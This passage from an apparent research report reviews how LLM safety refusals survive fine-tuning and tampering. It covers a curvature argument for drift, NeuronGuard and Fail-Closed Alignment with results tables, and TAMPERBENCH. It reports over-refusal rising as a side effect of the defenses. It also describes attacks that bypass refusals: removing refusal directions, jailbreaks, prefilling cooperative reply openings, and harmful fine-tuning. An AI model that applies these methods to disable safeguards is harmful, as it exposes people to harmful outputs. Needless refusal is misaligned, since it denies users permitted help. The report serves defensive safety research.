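*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why checking an update's direction in advance may not be enough. An update can start at right angles to every direction that matters for safety and still drift toward them.

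The argument depends on how the gradient changes during training. Let g be the gradient of the task loss at the start, s a direction to which safety is sensitive, and H the Hessian of the task loss. If g and s are at right angles, the first step doesn't move the model along s. After a step of size η, however, the gradient is approximately

g − ηHg

This new gradient can have a component along s even though g had none. If t is the total step size so far, meaning the learning rate times the number of steps, the drift along s is about

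drift ≈ ½ κt², where κ = sᵀHg

The number κ measures the coupling between the task and the safety direction. For example, if the task loss is −x − xs and training starts at x = 0 and s = 0 with a step size of 0.1, the first step changes only x, which becomes 0.1. The next three steps move s to 0.01, 0.03 and 0.06, because progress on the task creates a gradient along s.

If safety starts at the best point along s and worsens with curvature λ, the damage is

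½ λ × drift² ≈ λκ²t⁴ / 8

Doubling the amount of training would then multiply the damage by 16, so a short trial run could look safe even if a longer one would be unsafe.

This calculation assumes that safety depends sharply on a few directions and that the task is coupled to at least one of them. It also treats both curvatures as constant, so it describes only the early part of training, and it assumes plain gradient steps, whereas developers usually use optimizers that rescale them. Guo and colleagues' evidence that refusals are concentrated in a few sensitive directions supports the first assumption. The coupling is less certain, since it could be tiny for some tasks and large for others.

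In the toy example, the developer can prevent the drift by removing the component along s from every step, not just the first. In a real model, the sensitive directions may shift as the other weights change, so a fixed list of directions could go out of date. The curvature argument is therefore strongest against one-time checks. It doesn't explain why freezing failed for Wei and colleagues, because frozen weights can't drift. That failure needs another explanation, such as rerouting.

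### Spreading refusal across the model

Some researchers try to spread refusal across more of the model rather than localize it, so that damage to one pathway leaves others working.

*NeuronGuard* does this during fine-tuning, which makes it a protection method. Like NeST, it uses a classifier at each layer to choose neurons, in this case the 5 percent that point most strongly to "harmful". The training loss for safety has three parts:

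L_safe = L_refuse + L_refuse without the selected neurons + D

The first term trains the intact model to refuse, and the second trains it to refuse with the selected neurons set to zero. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two versions' outputs, keeps them similar. Every 200 steps the method fits new classifiers and selects neurons again, so it next switches off the neurons that have recently taken over refusal.

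The gradient from safety training can oppose the gradient from the developer's own task. When it does, the method picks one of the two at random and removes the part that opposes the other. For example, if the gradients are (1, 1) and (−1, 0), correcting the first gives (0, 1), which no longer opposes the second.

After fine-tuning on sentiment data, removing safety neurons gave an attack success rate of 89 percent in an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B and 4 percent in the protected one. When the method selected neurons only once instead of repeatedly, the rate was 29 percent, so much of the protection comes from repeating the selection. With the method, sentiment accuracy fell only from 93 to 92 percent, but Qwen2.5's score on math problems fell from 65 to 58 percent. The main experiments don't measure over-refusal, which is a concern because the safety loss uses only examples of refusals.

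*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* spreads refusal over directions in the model's internal states. It is a strengthening method. In each of ten rounds, it finds a direction whose removal stops the model from refusing, then trains the model to refuse without that direction or any found earlier. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors spanning all the directions found so far, the model trains on harmful requests with each internal state h replaced by

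h′ = h − QQᵀh

A second part of the loss keeps its answers to harmless prompts close to those of the original model.

The table compares each model before and after this training. The jailbreak column averages results across six kinds of attack. The next column averages results from removing two newly computed refusal directions, one at a time.

| Model | ASR under jailbreaks | ASR with a direction removed | Safe XSTest prompts refused |
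|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 65.0% → 0.8% | 28% → 54% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 92.5% → 8.5% | 2% → 8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 92.0% → 0.8% | 2% → 12% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 52.0% → 0.0% | 0% → 24% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | n/a | 6% → 4% |

The gains in safety are large, but over-refusal rose in four of the five models. The true increase in over-refusal may be larger, since the training data included helpful answers to 200 XSTest prompts and the test used only the remaining 50.

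The training created a lot of redundancy in Llama 3. Removing all ten directions found during training raised its attack success rate only from 0 to 1 percent. In a comparison model trained with just the latest direction removed in each round, the rate rose to 97 percent under the same test. Yet one of the newly computed directions in the table still raised the strengthened Llama's rate to 17 percent, so the original ten didn't cover every weak point. The strengthened model also complied with more than 83 percent of harmful requests when its reply began with a few cooperative words.

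### Removing parts and retraining them

A model that still refuses after losing some of its parts may not keep refusing after more training. Removing parts leaves the rest of the model unchanged, but fine-tuning can change every part together, including the backups, and keeps adjusting them as long as that improves performance on the task.

Suppose a model has five refusal pathways, each contributing 2 to a refusal score, and refuses whenever the total exceeds a compliance score of 1. Removing four pathways leaves a score of 2, so the model still refuses. But if fine-tuning shrank all five contributions to 0.2, the total would be 1 and the model would comply, even though every pathway still exists. Fine-tuning could also make the model comply by raising the compliance score to 10 and leaving the pathways unchanged. Redundancy could still slow the loss of refusal, because training has to overcome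 a total of 10 instead of the 2 from a single pathway.

The theory behind *NeuronGuard* makes the limited scope explicit. If a layer has s safety neurons and an attacker can exploit each with probability α, the chance of exploiting at least one is

1 − (1 − α)ˢ

If the model has been trained to work without a share ρ of its safety neurons, the exponent becomes (1 − ρ)s. With ten safety neurons, α = 0.3 and ρ = 0.8, the chance falls from 97 to 51 percent. But the proof assumes that the attacker changes only the safety neurons, and by a limited amount, and ordinary fine-tuning satisfies neither condition.

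*NeuronGuard* preserves refusals during the fine-tuning it supervises, but its main tests then use jailbreaks and neuron removal, not later fine-tuning without that supervision. *Fail-Closed Alignment* also tests jailbreaks and removal. Its LoRA results cover using LoRA to install the redundancy, not whether the redundancy survives later LoRA fine-tuning by someone else. Applying either method to a repaired model might make the repair last longer, but nobody seems to have tried it.

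### Defenses under systematic attack

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test of how well refusals survive changes to the model. It tests 21 open models with up to 8 billion weights against nine threats, ranging from fine-tuning on harmless data to deliberate attacks on the weights or internal states.

For each model and threat, the researchers tried many training settings and kept the one that produced the most harmful model among those whose scores fell by no more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that limit, one model with 8 billion weights dropped from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro. A model that degraded may comply with harmful requests but be unable to give much useful help.

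The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects whether a reply complies and how specific and convincing it is. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under their worst threat. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion weights were about as easy to damage, so size offered no obvious protection.

Five of the 21 were versions of Llama 3 8B with published defenses. One, ReFAT, trains the model to refuse with a refusal direction removed, much like a single round of the fail-closed method. It also scored above 0.74 in the worst case. This is the best available evidence that surviving the removal of a refusal direction doesn't guarantee surviving fine-tuning, although ReFAT lacks the redundancy that ten rounds are meant to create.

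Another defense, TAR, lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses themselves to three models. RSN-Tune, which keeps safety neurons apart from ordinary ones, left the average score under deliberate attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3 8B. The separation therefore gave almost no protection against these attacks. This result is weaker evidence of how the method handles harmless fine-tuning, which is what Zhao and colleagues designed it for.

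All these defenses act before the damage, so this report counts them as strengthening. Hossain and colleagues concentrate on them because a company that releases a model's weights can't make users protect or repair it later. Their results don't directly measure how long a repair lasts. Still, a repaired model facing new fine-tuning is in much the same position as a strengthened one, and there is no obvious reason its refusals would resist that fine-tuning better. They could resist it less well, since the repair leaves the earlier damage in the weights.

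Deliberate attacks also did more damage than harmless fine-tuning. Undefended Llama 3 8B Instruct averaged 0.85 after attacks but 0.35 after harmless fine-tuning, even with settings chosen to do the most harm. A defense called CRL did not change the average after attacks, but it lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning to 0.26. The average after harmless fine-tuning is the relevant one for a developer with harmless data.

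The defenses worked better against milder attacks. Hossain and colleagues tuned two of them against a weakened attack with less training and far less harmful data. One, Booster, lowered Qwen3 8B's score after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On Llama 3 8B Instruct, a version of TAR lowered the score from 0.39 to 0.22. Against the full attack, neither defense got any model below 0.82. Freezing also worked better against milder attacks in experiments by Wei and colleagues. Such a method might usefully delay the loss of safety for a developer who makes small, harmless updates. The developer would still need to test for both harmful answers and over-refusal after every update, because a method that survives one update may fail after the next.
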